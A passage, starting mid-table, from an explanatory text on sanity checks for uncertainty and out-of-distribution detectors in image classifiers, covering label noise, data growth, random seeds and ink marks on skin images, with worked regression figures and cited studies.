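| It fires on harmless changes of style | Recolour familiar pictures or change the camera | Stay the same unless a reasonable hypothesis changes its answer |
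| It vanishes as data grow | Add 1,000 ordinary pictures, then a labelled husky in a desert | Stay high on other huskies in deserts after the first step and fall after the second |
| It changes with random seed alone | Rebuild the whole detector with new seeds | Rank the pictures in nearly the same order |

A score for concept ambiguity can legitimately rise somewhat with label noise, because noisy labels make it harder to tell which hypothesis is correct. In the regression with 50 lions and 50 huskies, raising the noise variance from 1 to 4 raises the epistemic variance of an ordinary lion from 0.01 to 0.04, while that of a lion in snow stays at 2. A score is suspect if noise brings ordinary pictures close to the contested ones. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, tested how label noise affects mutual information and an approximation to it that sums a separate term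 for each class. The approximation responded less to noise in networks trained end to end, but both scores did worse with pretrained networks.

Testing a detector on one change of style is not enough to show that it measures what it claims. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports separate results for ink marks on skin images that are similar in colour to the lesion and marks that are not. One detector that uses a network's features had an error rate of 55% on the similar colours and 62% on the others. Testing it only on ink similar in colour to the lesion, such as red, would have overestimated how well it detects ink in general.

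The regression again shows what to expect from the check on data growth. Adding more ordinary pictures leaves the variance of the lion in snow at 2, but labeling one picture of a lion in snow lowers it to 0.67. Young's test formalizes the first step. A falling score on infrared pictures is less suspicious, since more data can legitimately settle how the hypotheses extrapolate, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues with planes, dogs and trucks.

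Seeds matter most in small ensembles. If half of all training runs end at rule A and half at rule B, all three members of a three-member ensemble agree about the husky a quarter of the time, which gives a score of zero by chance. With ten members, this happens about once in 500 ensembles. A score can also be wrong even when it is stable across seeds. Nearly every run of the two-weight classifier follows rule B, so new seeds would give the same score each time, and the user would discover the mistake only by comparing swapped pictures with matched ones.
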